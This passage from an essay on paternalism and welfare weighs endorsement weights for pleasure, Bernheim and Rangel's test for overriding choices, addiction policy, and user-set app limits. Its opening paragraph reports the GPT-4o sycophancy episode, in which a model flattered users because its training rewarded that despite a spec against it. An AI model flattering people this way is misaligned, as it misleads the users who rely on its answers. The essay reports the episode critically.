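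The sycophancy episode offers some support for this approach, but it also shows that agreeing on a norm isn't enough to make a model follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and a model that followed it would not have flattered people just because they liked it. However, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and its training rewarded something else.

Norms also can't replace every measurement of welfare. A health service with money for either a heroin prescription clinic or a youth orchestra needs some idea of how much each would benefit people, and it can't work that out from its role alone. People negotiating the norms will also have views about pleasure. If they think a drug user's comfort counts for little, they may write rules for the drug service that neglect it, which would apply an endorsement weight without stating it as a number. Requiring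 all stakeholders to agree gives users some protection, because they would be among the stakeholders and could object. A majority vote, which has the faults already described for common judgement, would protect them much less. But users, their families, doctors and neighbours may not agree on anything, and then someone has to decide whose objection can be overruled.

### Who sets the weights

Bernheim and Rangel recognize a danger in their own proposal. Once a government may say that someone's choices don't reveal what is good for them, it can condemn almost any way of life in the name of people's "true" interests. They give the example of homosexuality, which psychiatrists classified as a disorder until fairly recently because it departed from a norm, although no one had shown that anything was wrong with how gay people made decisions. They therefore argue that a government should override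 a choice only when there is objective scientific evidence that choices and preferences systematically differ in cases of that kind. They think addiction meets this standard but musical taste doesn't, even if someone might seem much better off with Vivaldi than with a rock band.

This test doesn't support a low endorsement weight that other people have chosen. Even when it can show that a man didn't prefer the dose he took, it can't show that his pleasure from it was worth a tenth of some other pleasure. An official who applied R_E to a willing addict, whose decision-making works normally, would be doing what Bernheim and Rangel warn against.

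Using the same weight for everyone will be wrong for many people, even if the weight is well meant. In the phone experiment, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average was 48 minutes. Cutting everyone's use by that amount would take away at least 38 minutes a day that the first group wanted, and leave the second group with more than 50 minutes they didn't want. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* likewise says that a single default can't suit every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

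Letting people set their own weights, for example by setting a limit on an app, avoids much of this, but others can still influence the result. Allcott and colleagues suggest that platforms could either prompt users to set limits or turn on a default limit that users can change. Whoever picks the default will affect many people who never change it. Milli and colleagues tried an even lighter intervention. They ranked tweets by what users wanted and favoured tweets less hostile to political opponents only when there was a tie. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more from their own side.

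A limit also has to be firm enough to work without trapping people who have a good reason to exceed it. In the phone experiment, some participants could extend a limit at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. Temptation may pass during a delay, so the person's final decision may be closer to what they really prefer. A clinic could likewise make an unwilling addict wait for a dose. The willing addict would wait the 20 minutes and then take it. Anyone who still wanted to stop him would have to argue that his pleasure is worth less than he thinks.
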